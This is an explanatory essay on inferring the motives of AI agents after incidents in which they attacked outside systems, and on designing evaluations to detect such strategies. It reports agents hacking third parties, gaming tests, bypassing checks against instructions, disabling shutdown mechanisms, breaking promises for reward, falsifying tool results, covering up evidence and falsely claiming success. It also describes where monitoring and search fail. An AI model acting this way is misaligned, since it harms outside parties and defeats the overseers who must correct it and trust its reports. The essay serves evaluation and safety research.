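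Two agents can cheat in the same way but differ in what they hide, so showing that an agent cheated does not show that it intended to deceive. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3 both rewrote their code to satisfy a test that contradicted the task. Gemini did this in all 120 runs and never explained the conflict. Kimi did it in 83 of its runs, but in 70 of those it described the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. Test results alone would not have distinguished the two. Asking the models beforehand would not have helped either, because Kimi never chose a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, and across the whole study the models' stated willingness to cheat was almost unrelated to how often they cheated.

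### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can predict what a system will do from its physics, from what its designer built it to do, or from the beliefs and goals that would make sense of its behaviour. He called the last method the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer can't calculate its electrical states, but can often guess its next move by assuming that it wants to win. For Dennett, we are justified in saying that a system has goals when this helps us predict what it will do.

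The July agents pass this test easily. An observer who assumed that they wanted to satisfy a strict scorer could have predicted that they would look for the scorer's code and worry about their transcripts. That observer would have had little idea what the agents would do next from a list of network connections alone.

Critics think that a system may lack intent even when it is useful to describe it as having intent. John Searle pointed out that we can say a dry lawn is thirsty, but the lawn only behaves as if it were. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It would behave like a thinking person without thinking, so Block concluded that what happens inside a system matters too. Daniel Dennett replied that if a description keeps leading to correct predictions, it captures a real pattern, and there may be no further fact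 about what the system "really" wants.

An investigator doesn't have to settle this dispute, but the critics' point matters in practice because two systems can behave alike in every test so far, work differently inside, and then behave differently in the next situation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI misbehavior, takes a view close to Dennett's and treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behavior across many contexts. It also warns that a model may have no single coherent motive. One part of the network might drive an action while another part represents the action as wrong. This could explain why the Mythos 5 agent wrote that publishing on the real registry was "NOT okay" and later published there, though other explanations also fit.

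### One policy, many goals

If several goals predict the same behavior, we can't use the intentional stance to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that several goals always fit the same behavior unless we make assumptions about how the agent plans. They were writing about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

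They split an agent into a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behavior. The behavior itself, meaning what the agent does in every situation, is the policy π. A planner and a reward function together explain the policy if

p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes this true. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Here are four explanations of an agent that attacks an outside server when its task is blocked:

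| What the agent values | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Passing the benchmark | Competently |
| Nothing at all | Does the same thing whatever it values |
| Taking exactly the actions it takes | Picks the most rewarding next action |
| Failing the benchmark | As badly as a competent planner plans well |

The last explanation works because an agent that wants to fail, and always picks the action that is worst for its own goal, does the same things as a competent agent that wants to pass.

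When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that it doesn't help to identify the agent's goal. Given a description of the policy, a few extra lines of code can produce an explanation in which the agent values nothing, or one in which it values doing exactly what it does. Both are therefore about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds only a few lines, so an explanation in which the agent wants to fail is about as simple as one in which it wants to pass.

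These results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find sensible is more complicated than the silly ones. They cite, for example, an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation of their behaviour has to specify how much the irrelevant number biased each purchase, and the policy alone doesn't contain that information.

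The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. Real investigators have seen only some runs. Many of the explanations they are considering agree about those runs but predict different behavior in situations nobody has tried, so testing the agent in those situations can distinguish them. But behavioral experiments can't distinguish explanations built to predict the same behavior in every situation. People rule those out by making assumptions about what counts as sensible planning, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

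Some of these assumptions are safe, such as that 700 agents didn't break into Hugging Face in a failed attempt to lose. Others change what we conclude about intent. When Mythos 5 treated the public internet as a simulation, it may have had acceptable goals and reasoned badly, or it may have reasoned toward the conclusion that let it continue. Anthropic moved from the first interpretation toward the second after its replays produced behavior that the original transcripts didn't contain.

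### Putting a number on goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned Dennett's idea into a formula. The formula measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or its right. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on wanting cheese gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual choice is

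0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

The figure for a coin flip is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward the cheese. A mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away, because its choices depend on the cheese just as reliably.

The measure accounts for how easy a goal is to reach, which a success rate does not. When MacDermott and colleagues made the goal in a small grid world easier to reach, the score of a perfect player fell. Success is weaker evidence that the player was aiming for the goal when many ways of behaving lead to it. By the same logic, a break-in that took hundreds of coordinated steps is much better evidence of a goal than taking a flag left in an open folder.

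Identifying an agent's goal is harder than showing that it has one. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent's actions can affect its final goal only through certain intermediate steps, the agent will look at least as goal-directed toward those steps as toward the goal. For example, if an agent cares only about a flag and can reach it only by controlling a server, it will appear to care at least as much about controlling the server as about the flag. Observers who see agents collect servers and credentials therefore can't tell from this alone whether the agents value access for its own sake.

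The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher measures. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of taking those actions, which is one of the silly explanations in the table above. The researcher avoids this by leaving the agent's actions out of the list of possible goals. This is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann said was unavoidable. If the researcher leaves out the outcome the agent is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

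Computing the score requires being able to run other policies in the same environment, so nobody could calculate it from the July transcripts alone. The published tests also used a grid of 40 squares, which is much simpler than a cluster of servers. A high score would support the claim that the behaviour served a goal, but would not show that the agent represented that goal. MacDermott and colleagues think looking inside the network may be a better way to test for that, once the methods are good enough.

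*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt and colleagues, 2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities toward a given goal. This helps distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that isn't trying. But the researchers supply the goal, so the method isn't designed to discover what an agent was pursuing when it departed from its assigned task.

### Four explanations of an out-of-bounds attack

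The evidence from 2026 gives investigators of a real incident at least four plausible explanations to consider. An agent may attack because it is seeking a passing score, because training gave it a habit of probing its surroundings, because other agents are attacking, or because it has mistaken the target for part of the exercise. All four explanations fit the attack itself, but they predict different behaviour when conditions change.

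| Explanation | The score no longer matters | The agent works alone | The operator says the target is real and off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking the score | Stops | Continues if it can find a way | Stops if breaking the rule could cost it the score |
| Habit of probing | Continues | Continues | May continue |
| Following peers | Continues while others do | Rarely starts | Continues while others do |
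| Mistaking the scope | Probably stops | Continues | Stops |

Each explanation fits some of the evidence. In Anthropic's replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, an explicit note from the operator ended the attacks, as we would expect if the model had been mistaken about scope. In Vaid's experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna agents rarely cheated until they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. OpenAI found probing in training tasks unrelated to hacking.

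More than one explanation can also apply to the same agent. A mistake about scope explains why an agent saw nothing wrong with attacking a company, but not why it kept trying for a thousand steps. An agent might find a message board through a habit of probing, join an attack because others had, and choose its part by asking what would help it pass.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows why watching an attack reveals so little about its cause. To compare two explanations, we take the odds we gave them beforehand and multiply by how much more strongly one of them predicted what we saw:

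new odds = old odds × P(observation if score-seeking) ÷ P(observation if habit)

Suppose an investigator thinks at first that score-seeking and habit are equally likely. The probabilities below are invented.

| Observation | If score-seeking | If habit | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attacks | 0.9 | 0.8 | Score-seeking, 1.1 to 1 |
| It keeps probing after the score is removed | 0.1 | 0.7 | Habit, 7 to 1 |
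| It stops after the score is removed | 0.9 | 0.3 | Score-seeking, 3 to 1 |

Seeing the attack raises the probability of score-seeking only from 50% to 53%. If the investigator then removes the score, the probability falls to 14% if the agent keeps probing and rises to 77% if it stops. The attack is the most dramatic of these observations but the least informative, because it is about equally likely under both explanations.

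Observing more attacks is of limited help in telling whether agents attack to raise their score or out of habit, because nobody can predict the attack rate under either explanation to within ten points. If score-seeking agents attacked in exactly 90% of runs and habitual ones in exactly 80%, a few hundred runs would be enough to tell them apart. But if habit could plausibly produce any rate from 70% to 95%, 90 attacks in 100 runs would fit both explanations.

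Removing the score doesn't rule out the other explanations either. An agent that follows its peers might also keep probing 70% of the time, as long as its peers do. The investigator would have to run the agent alone to distinguish this from habit. If the chance of probing is then still 70% under habit but only 10% under peer-following, continued probing favors habit by 7 to 1 again.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, used this approach on a large scale at AISI. They give the example of a model that interferes with its own shutdown less often than other models. It may care less about its survival, or it may be less inclined to interfere with anything people have set up. The rate of interference alone can't show which explanation is right. Changing whether the interference would work gives more direct evidence, because only an agent that wants to survive has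 a reason to respond to that change.

Researchers independently varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplace settings and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. Six of the features, such as whether a forbidden action would achieve its purpose, should matter to a model that is calculating its advantage. The other six, such as the calendar date, have little to do with that calculation. The two groups explained misbehavior about equally well, and this did not change as models became more capable. At least in these settings, treating a model as purely strategic would leave out about half of what influenced its behavior.

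Järviniemi and colleagues also describe an error that can affect incident replays. Researchers who adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves, then remove one feature and see less misbehavior, may wrongly conclude that the feature was the cause. They chose the scenario because it produced an unusually high rate of misbehavior, so almost any change would tend to lower the rate. An investigator who replays a run because it went badly faces the same problem, and should also replay the run unchanged and with changes that ought to make no difference.

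### Measuring reward-seeking

Removing the score works as a test only if the agent believes the score is gone, and a model that reads this in its prompt may suspect a trick. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to avoid this problem. The work, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, appeared on OpenAI's blog on July 21, the same day the company announced its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack.

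Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader, or scorer, rewards. A well-behaved reward-seeker looks identical to a model that does what its developer wants, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell the two apart, the researchers train a false belief about the grader into the model. They continue its training on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that describe what the grader prefers but never show a model acting on that preference.

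One new belief isn't enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and adopts it, the model may have guessed that users like it too. So the researchers make two copies. One learns that the grader prefers style f and the developer prefers the opposite, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the developer prefers f

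A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases, though the model trained to please users still leaned toward the grader on three of four task sets.

The next tests used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it needed that tool to finish. The invented documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing and a leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse.

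| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward, whereas a fixed habit of finishing tasks would have produced similar rates in both columns. The gap for harmless matters of coding style also grew during training. The model's preferences between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less, so it is unlikely to have simply become more responsive to authority in general.

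This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce a model that seeks the score itself. It is weaker evidence about the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI has described the agents in that attack as reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run of a much older model, mostly on short programming tasks. They had to adjust the method a good deal before it worked, so finding no gap in a new model might mean only that the method had failed to instil the new beliefs. They also don't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining.

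Cheating on a test doesn't by itself make a model a reward-seeker. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests without considering what the grader wants. The researchers also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Both had learned to edit the tests, but their sensitivity to the grader was very different. The average gap on one coding-style choice, a measure of that sensitivity, rose from 33 to 86 points for one model, but only from 2 to 15 for the other.

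### What METR wants investigators to ask

A week after OpenAI's announcement, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate AI systems after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have outsiders lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones.

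Investigators should establish which models took part and under what conditions, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they tried to deceive people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They should also investigate the cause, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

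Investigators can't answer most of these questions from transcripts alone. METR therefore asks for permission to run the models in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. It also suggests retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears, which would be the most direct test of whether training created a habit. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

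METR's August investigators couldn't run the internal research model, so they could describe what the agents did and wrote but couldn't test whether score-seeking or habit caused it. Companies can make such tests easier by saving what investigators need to replay an agent's run. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the full message history and copies of the file system, and notes that investigators may have to simulate any outside services the agent used. In October, METR argued that companies should also protect their logging tools as critical security infrastructure, because agents have begun to cover up evidence.

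The essay also describes a small investigation. Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a minor change to some software, but a check blocked the commit because of a long list of existing errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, against its instructions. The investigators suspected that it was avoiding work, so they expected fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors to fix, and they found this. If the model was also trying to deceive its developer, it should have preferred a narrow review of its work that would miss the workaround, but it was never more likely to choose one after cheating. The investigators concluded that the model was avoiding work and found no substantial evidence of anything worse, though they acknowledged that it might have recognized that it was being tested.

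### How much intent matters

An agent's motives make little difference to the people it harms. Hugging Face had to lock out the agents and replace its credentials whether the agents were seeking a score or following other agents. Scientific American writes that agents need no agenda of their own to do damage. Ciaran Martin argues that people have to answer for what agents do, since people create them and give them their tasks.

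This view is strong because a working network barrier stops an agent acting for any of the four reasons, and nobody has to finish a months-long investigation before installing one. Legal responsibility can also rest on what a company knew and did, without anyone determining its agents' intent.

Motives matter more for choosing a lasting fix. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused and thought it was speeding up the system, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough. If it was deliberately escaping oversight, it will look for a way around the filter. The essay also lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. In one, models solving math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They stopped doing so once researchers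 made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

Motives also affect how we should expect an agent to behave in other situations. An agent that mistook a company for part of an exercise should be safe once it knows the company is real. A reward-seeking agent may behave perfectly when it thinks someone is scoring its conduct and differently when it thinks nobody is. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing such a model may only teach it which situations carry a penalty. An AISI researcher argues in *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs* that showing models sometimes do terrible things proves that current safety training is inadequate, but not that they do them for the strategic reasons that would make the problem very hard to solve.

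The two sides are mostly talking about different decisions. Isolation, monitoring and compensation shouldn't wait until we know why the agents acted as they did, but retraining should, because the wrong diagnosis can waste the effort or make things worse. Suppose OpenAI decided that its agents had misunderstood the scope and trained them on clearer rules. If they had really been seeking the score, they might learn to follow the rules only in tests where they expected the scorer to check.

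## Testing which strategies an agent finds

Investigators can't ask why an agent attacked a system unless somebody noticed the attack. Most benchmarks are poor at detecting attacks because their scores count only successes by the intended route and leave out whatever else the agent did.

### What ExploitGym's scores leave out

In the published ExploitGym tests, the best agent ran Claude Mythos Preview and solved 157 of the 898 tasks within two hours by exploiting the named flaw. GPT-5.5 solved 120, including 91 of the same tasks. Weaker agents solved four that neither of these did, so the seven agents together solved 190:

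157 + 120 − 91 + 4 = 190

Wang and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 up to six hours per task. Including those runs, agents solved 239 tasks, 49 more than without them. Mythos Preview probably solved most of the extra tasks, because it was still solving new ones well after two hours, while Opus 4.6 stopped improving within about 30 minutes. Some of the gain may come from having another attempt rather than more time. The best two-hour score did not include 82 tasks that some agent could solve as intended.

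The scores reveal even less about other routes, which appear only when the flags are set beside the successes.

| Model | Flags captured | Through the named flaw | By another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

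GPT-5.4 solved more than three times as many tasks as Opus 4.6 in the intended way, but Opus 4.6 captured nearly twice as many flags by other routes. The score is still a rough guide to how often an agent finds other routes, since the two strongest agents also captured the most flags that way, though in the opposite order.

The last column probably understates what the agents could find. An agent that succeeds through the named flaw has no reason to look for another. The column also counts only routes that led to the flag, so a run in which an agent attacked some other system and got nothing from it would look like any other failure. However, some agents may have remembered a published flaw in an old version of the software rather than discovered one.

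Wang and colleagues came closer to testing strategy discovery when they reran the solved tasks with standard defenses switched on. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120, and GPT-5.4 on 3 of its 54. The other four models failed on all of theirs. The tasks were otherwise unchanged, and the defenses blocked the route that had worked before, so an agent that succeeded had found a way around them. But the rerun covered only tasks that agents had already solved, and only attacks through the named flaw counted.

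### Valid findings that earn no credit

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that audits the software around AI agents. One agent reads the code to find a path an attacker could use, and another tests that path on an isolated copy. The system found and exploited 59.3% of 72 known flaws in 12 open-source projects, compared with 38.4% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex running the same underlying model.

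The system also found eight flaws, in four projects, that did not match the benchmark's target flaws. Liang and colleagues reported these separately and left them out of the score, because a success meant finding a particular known flaw. For one project, they checked all five of the system's findings by hand. Two were valid and within the benchmark's scope, one was valid but outside it, and two were wrong. The share of correct findings is therefore 40%, or 60% if the one outside the scope is counted.

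The audit was authorized, so finding an unlisted flaw was useful. In a test like ExploitGym, an unlisted route could be a different flaw in the assigned target or an attack on someone else's system. An evaluator who records only that the agent missed the intended route can't tell which it was.

Testing a single known route also causes problems for defenders. In October, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) compared AI attack and repair in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* They note that success in a hacking test can involve actions outside the intended task, and give the Hugging Face attack as an example. In part of their study, agents took turns attacking and defending the same software. A different attack succeeded in 92 (18%) of the 524 intervals they examined in which the original attack had stopped working.

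Many of these intervals came from the same continuing sessions, and in some the defender was still working, so 18% isn't a failure rate for finished repairs. But replaying only the original attack would have revealed no problem in any of the 524.

### What a test should record

A test of strategy discovery needs a fuller record of each run than a pass or a failure.

| What to record | Why it matters |
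|---|---|
| Every route the agent tried, including those that failed | An attack that fails today may work for a more capable model |
| The agent's first step out of scope, and what it had tried before | Some agents leave after the intended route fails, others while it is still open |
| The time and budget used at each step | A longer run gives an agent more chances to break a rule |
| Contact with other agents, including anything they left behind | An agent that copies a strategy did not discover it |
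| How the run ended | An agent may solve the task, report failure, wrongly claim success, run out of budget or crash |

An agent that never attacks an outside system may not have thought of it, may have tried and failed, or may have decided against it. Liang and colleagues show how to separate finding an attack path from using one. Their system found 71.8% of the attack paths when it only had to read the code, and it exploited 88.0% of the flaws when the researchers described them in advance. In the run they examined most closely, 20 of the 29 failures happened because the system had not found the attack path.

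They also tested whether the system was recognizing familiar code instead of analyzing it. They renamed the functions and variables in 20 tasks, removed the comments and moved the relevant files, without changing how the software worked. The share of paths found fell only from 71.7% to 68.3%, so the system did not depend much on names or file locations.

Codex scored low in the same study partly because it stopped too early. Of its 216 runs, 83 succeeded and 29 ran out of budget. In another 92, the agent declared that it had finished although the check found no success, and 88 of these still had budget left. When Liang and colleagues raised the budget fourfold and told the agent to keep going, its success rate rose from 38.4% to 45.8%. An evaluator interested in misconduct would also want to know in how many of those 92 runs the agent reported failure and in how many it falsely claimed success.

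The July records weren't kept with this kind of analysis in mind. According to METR, the transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset, and some agents had falsified tool results. A test should therefore keep a timed log somewhere the agent can't reach.

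Designers can show that a strategy was unanticipated only if they list the strategies they expect before the test begins. Reviewers can then compare the agents' actions with this list. They should label new strategies within the permitted scope separately from those outside it. For those outside it, they could use the two scales in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), which rate how far an agent knowingly went beyond its limits and what it did to avoid detection.

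### Removing impossible tasks or planting them

A designer who wants to measure hacking ability has good reasons to remove impossible tasks. These tasks waste money, lower every agent's score for reasons unrelated to skill, and put agents in the situation that preceded the July attack. AISI has chosen this approach and is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

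It is hard to know which tasks to remove from a benchmark built from real flaws. After the two-hour ExploitGym runs, 708 of the 898 tasks remained unsolved. Dropping them all would have discarded the 49 that agents solved in the longer runs. Over many attempts, OpenAI's models later solved all but 198 tasks, although OpenAI did not check which flaw the models had used in each. Dropping every unsolved task also removes the hardest solvable ones, which are the most useful for measuring a stronger model.

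Even a perfectly screened test, in which the intended route always works, can't show what agents do when they meet broken tools, missing files or contradictory instructions in ordinary use. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about model cards, the documents that companies publish with new models. He argues that they report far less cheating than METR found on its hardest tasks because cheating reaches such high rates only when tasks are very difficult or impossible.

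The alternative is to include tasks that the designers know to be impossible, as *ImpossibleBench* does for programming. ExploitGym's materials would make this fairly easy, because each task comes with the change that fixed the flaw. An evaluator could apply that fix to a solvable task to make a second version without the named flaw. Giving agents one version or the other at random, with equal budgets, would show how much closing the intended route changes their behavior. The July records can't provide this comparison.

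The scorer should count an accurate report that the flaw is gone as a success. In some runs, evaluators should also tell the agents that such reports earn credit, since giving models an acceptable way to stop has reduced cheating by some of them in experiments. Tasks with the flaw removed should be a minority, or agents may learn to declare every difficult task broken.

Planting impossible tasks pressures agents to leave the permitted scope, so it is safe only in a sealed environment where every outside company is simulated. The results also shouldn't count toward the capability score. An evaluator can use tasks verified as solvable to measure what an agent can do, and a separate set of matched pairs to measure what it does when the intended method is unavailable. Removing impossible tasks from the first set is sensible, but removing them from both would make the behavior that caused the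 incidents harder to find.

### How many runs a rare behavior takes

In AISI's July tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the true rate would be about 4.5% to 14%.

The average also combines models with very different rates. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their combined 44. Those 44 runs are limited evidence of safety, because if the five models misbehaved 6% of the time, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no misbehavior in 44 runs.

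If a behavior occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Runs | Chance of missing a 1% behavior | Chance of missing a 0.1% behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 299 | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

A behavior that occurs in 1% of runs will usually not appear in a test of twenty runs, but will almost certainly appear in a test of a thousand. A developer that runs tens of thousands of agents should therefore expect to see behavior that never appeared in a small test, even if the model has not changed.

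Measuring a change in how often a behavior occurs takes more runs than seeing it once. An evaluator needs about 2,300 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate at the usual 5% significance level. If a developer retrains a model, repeats a test 100 times and sees no attacks, the developer has learned little about whether the retraining worked.

The formula also holds only if someone notices the behavior whenever it occurs. If a monitor catches only half the cases, the chance of missing a 1% behavior in 299 runs rises from 5% to 22%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why the first search missed the company's fourth incident. That search relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and it overlooked a set in which the model had internet access. In a later, wider search, an initial filter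 flagged 9.2 million transcripts, still too many for people to read, so a model reviewed them.

A report of no incidents also means little unless it gives the number of runs. METR (2026) announced at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The announcement did not give the number of runs, so outsiders can't calculate how high the rate of such hacking might still be.

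Rates from different collections of tasks are hard to compare. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of about 141,000 runs, or roughly 1 in 23,500. At that rate, there is a 96% chance that the behavior wouldn't appear in 1,000 similar runs. But most of the 141,000 runs probably never combined a missing or hard-to-breach target with a route to the internet. An evaluator who deliberately created those conditions might see the behavior within a few dozen runs, but would then have to estimate separately how often the conditions arise in practice.

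### Why communicating agents are not separate samples

The calculations above assume that runs are independent, which fails when agents can influence one another. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 agents in 50 groups of 20, and each group shares a message board. Each group has a 1% chance that one agent discovers an attack and all 20 join in; otherwise, none of them attack. Each agent still has a 1% chance of attacking, but the chance that the test misses the behavior is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, compared with 0.004% for 1,000 independent agents.

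The useful sample size in this example is the number of groups. Similarly, the 1,200 agents on the July message board are a large sample for learning how agents behaved there, but close to a single observation of how often such a board leads to an attack. AISI's runs depended less on each other, but some agents reused what an earlier one had left online, so the interval of 4.5% to 14% is probably too narrow.

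Communication can also change the rate itself. On July 11, most of the agents on the board joined the attack after one demonstrated a way in. A test of isolated agents would have missed this, and a test of one connected group would have produced very different results that morning than that evening.

Evaluators therefore need both kinds of test. They can run agents separately, clearing away everything earlier agents left behind, to learn how often one agent finds a strategy alone. They can also run many separate groups of agents to learn how often a strategy spreads. Running many groups is expensive, which may be why there is little evidence of this kind for hacking tasks.

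### Cost, safety and coverage

GPT-5.5 cost an average of about $35 per ExploitGym task under the two-hour limit. At that price, running one task enough times to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in 1% of runs would cost about $10,000. For a behavior that occurs in 0.1% of runs, it would cost about $100,000. Agents that run for days, as some did in July, would cost far more. Evaluators can save money by restarting agents from a point where the intended route has already failed, as Anthropic did in its replays. The measured rate of the behavior then applies only to agents that reach that point, but comparing models or instructions can still be informative.

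The safety objection is more serious, because a test for attacks on outsiders may cause one. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and they used it to reach real people. Some agents in Slocum and colleagues' simulation exploited the real service that hosted it. Simulating the internet reduces the danger but gives agents more reason to think that nothing they do is real. Given what happened in July, evaluators should accept some loss of realism when they test agents without misuse filters. They can partly compensate by studying transcripts of ordinary work, where the agents' surroundings are real.

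Running a test does not change a model's weights, so a test can teach the behavior it is meant to detect only if material from it later enters training. A developer might train on the test tasks with a scorer that misses some of the cheating, or published transcripts might end up in a future model's training data. The first problem had already occurred in OpenAI's ordinary training, and the company now plans to better filter artificial training data that could reinforce misaligned behavior. Evaluators can also keep some tasks and scoring details private to make it harder for agents to plan around them, as the July agents did after reading about a check in the ExploitGym paper. Secrecy makes results harder to verify, so outside reviewers would need access to the private material.

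No finite test can cover every strategy, but evaluators can estimate how much they are still missing. A method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's uses the strategies that have appeared exactly once. If each run shows at most one strategy, the chance that the next run will show a new one is roughly

strategies seen exactly once ÷ total runs

Suppose 1,000 runs produce 12 kinds of out-of-scope strategy, five of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next run reveals a new kind is 5 ÷ 1,000, or about one in 200. If every kind has appeared many times, the list is probably close to complete for that model under those conditions. The estimate doesn't apply to a more capable model, a larger budget or a new set of tools, so evaluators would have to repeat the test whenever one of these changed.

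### What evaluators have changed since July

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company. It required research agents to run in more strongly isolated environments and removed the package store from that system. High-risk agents can now reach the internet only through a controlled service that supplies web content for specific needs.

OpenAI is also changing what it tests for. Besides its new measure of how often agents compromise systems outside their task, it plans more evaluations of unauthorized actions, deception and agents working together. It will run alignment tests on models it uses only internally, like the one behind most of the July attack. It also plans audits to find kinds of misbehavior that its existing tests would miss. Of these changes, the audits come closest to testing which strategies an agent finds.

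OpenAI now monitors agents' reasoning and actions while training and evaluating its frontier models, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In June, by contrast, on-call staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It is building finer network controls and monitors that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen into its cyber ranges. In July, its general security monitoring raised the alarm only after agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days. AISI is also searching its past evaluations for similar behavior, which should help show whether the ten runs were unusual.

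METR was already exploring ways to test how AI systems are likely to behave, as opposed to what they can do, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The Decoder reported that METR proposed reruns after the incident. These would let outside researchers measure how often the behavior occurs instead of relying on the runs that happened to cause an incident.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios that concentrating only on secure test environments is a "losing battle." She argued that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motivations, will look hard for holes in those environments. Cotra wants companies, researchers and governments to develop minimum standards and a new science of training models that aren't motivated to cheat. AISI instead emphasizes that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test the limits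 of its containment.

Containment limits the damage from strategies that no test has found, but it doesn't make agents less inclined to look for them. If no agent has escaped a sandbox in six months, the evaluator can tell whether that inclination has changed only if the test recorded failed escape attempts.
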